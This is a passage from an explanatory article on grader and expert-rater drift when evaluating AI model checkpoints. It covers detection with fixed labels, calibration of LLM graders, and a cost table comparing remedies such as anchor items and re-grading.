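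Developers can catch this by running the re-tuned grader on the first session's outputs and comparing its scores with the experts' first grades. In the masking campaign, a grader that fully matched the current experts would give those outputs an average of 66, whereas the experts first gave them an average of 60. Comparing the grader's scores with the experts' latest grades of the same outputs would show no difference. Li's monitoring method uses human labels that stay fixed from the start, so it could detect a re-tuned grader that had followed the experts' drift. But it would also raise an alarm if the experts had improved and the grader had correctly followed them. The developers would then have to replace the old labels before restarting the monitor.

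Calibrating a grader takes few human grades, so it is easy to do before deciding whose standard to keep. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that 30 to 100 essays with human scores removed most of the error that calibration could remove from language models that score essays. Calibration mattered because two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but no more accurate. A calibrated grader takes on the standard of the people who supplied the grades, so the developers should choose that standard before collecting them.

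Keeping the grader fixed can also be a mistake. In the ICLR study, the fixed rater kept rewarding wording that human reviewers had learned to discount. Its overall agreement with the reviewers didn't reveal this, because at 0.245 it was close to the reviewers' agreement with one another. If the experts' new standard is better, developers should update the grader to match it and then treat the old and new versions as separate raters.

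### What each remedy costs

For the table, suppose a campaign covers 12 checkpoints with 100 new outputs each, and every grade costs $13, the rough figure from Zhang and Esposito's interview study. Suppose also that retraining takes six experts three hours each and that an expert grades three outputs an hour. Finally, suppose re-grading one criterion takes a fifth as long as a full grade, because the expert still has to read the output.

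| Remedy | Work | Cost | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the experts | 18 hours | $700 | All earlier grades |
| Correcting scores with 25 anchor items in each later session | 275 grades | $3,600 | Drift that differs between old and new outputs; standard error of 2.4 points |
| Correcting scores with 100 anchor items in each later session | 1,100 grades | $14,300 | The same kind of drift; standard error of 1.2 points |
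| Re-grading one criterion for six checkpoints | 600 partial grades | $1,600 | Changes on other criteria |
| Re-grading everything in one shuffled block | 1,200 grades | $15,600 | Faults in the experts' current standard |

Retraining is cheap, but its effect is uncertain, since the examiners in Sturman and colleagues' study hardly responded to feedback on their severity. Retraining also changes the grading standard on a known date, so the experts should grade the same anchor items shortly before and after it to let the developers measure the change.

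Correcting scores precisely costs nearly as much as regrading every output, but developers can use anchor items to detect drift while training is still running. A team might grade 25 anchor items per session and pay for more grading only when the drift is large enough to change a decision. For example, if the measured drift is −2 points, the corrected decay is 3 points, and the team would stop training only at 10 points of decay, it has little reason to spend another $15,600 on regrading everything.

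Re-grading everything puts all the checkpoints under one standard, but the experts may be the same tired people whose late grades caused the concern. A break beforehand would help, as would including some experts new to the campaign. The developers should keep the original grades, because they can't tell how far the standard moved without them.
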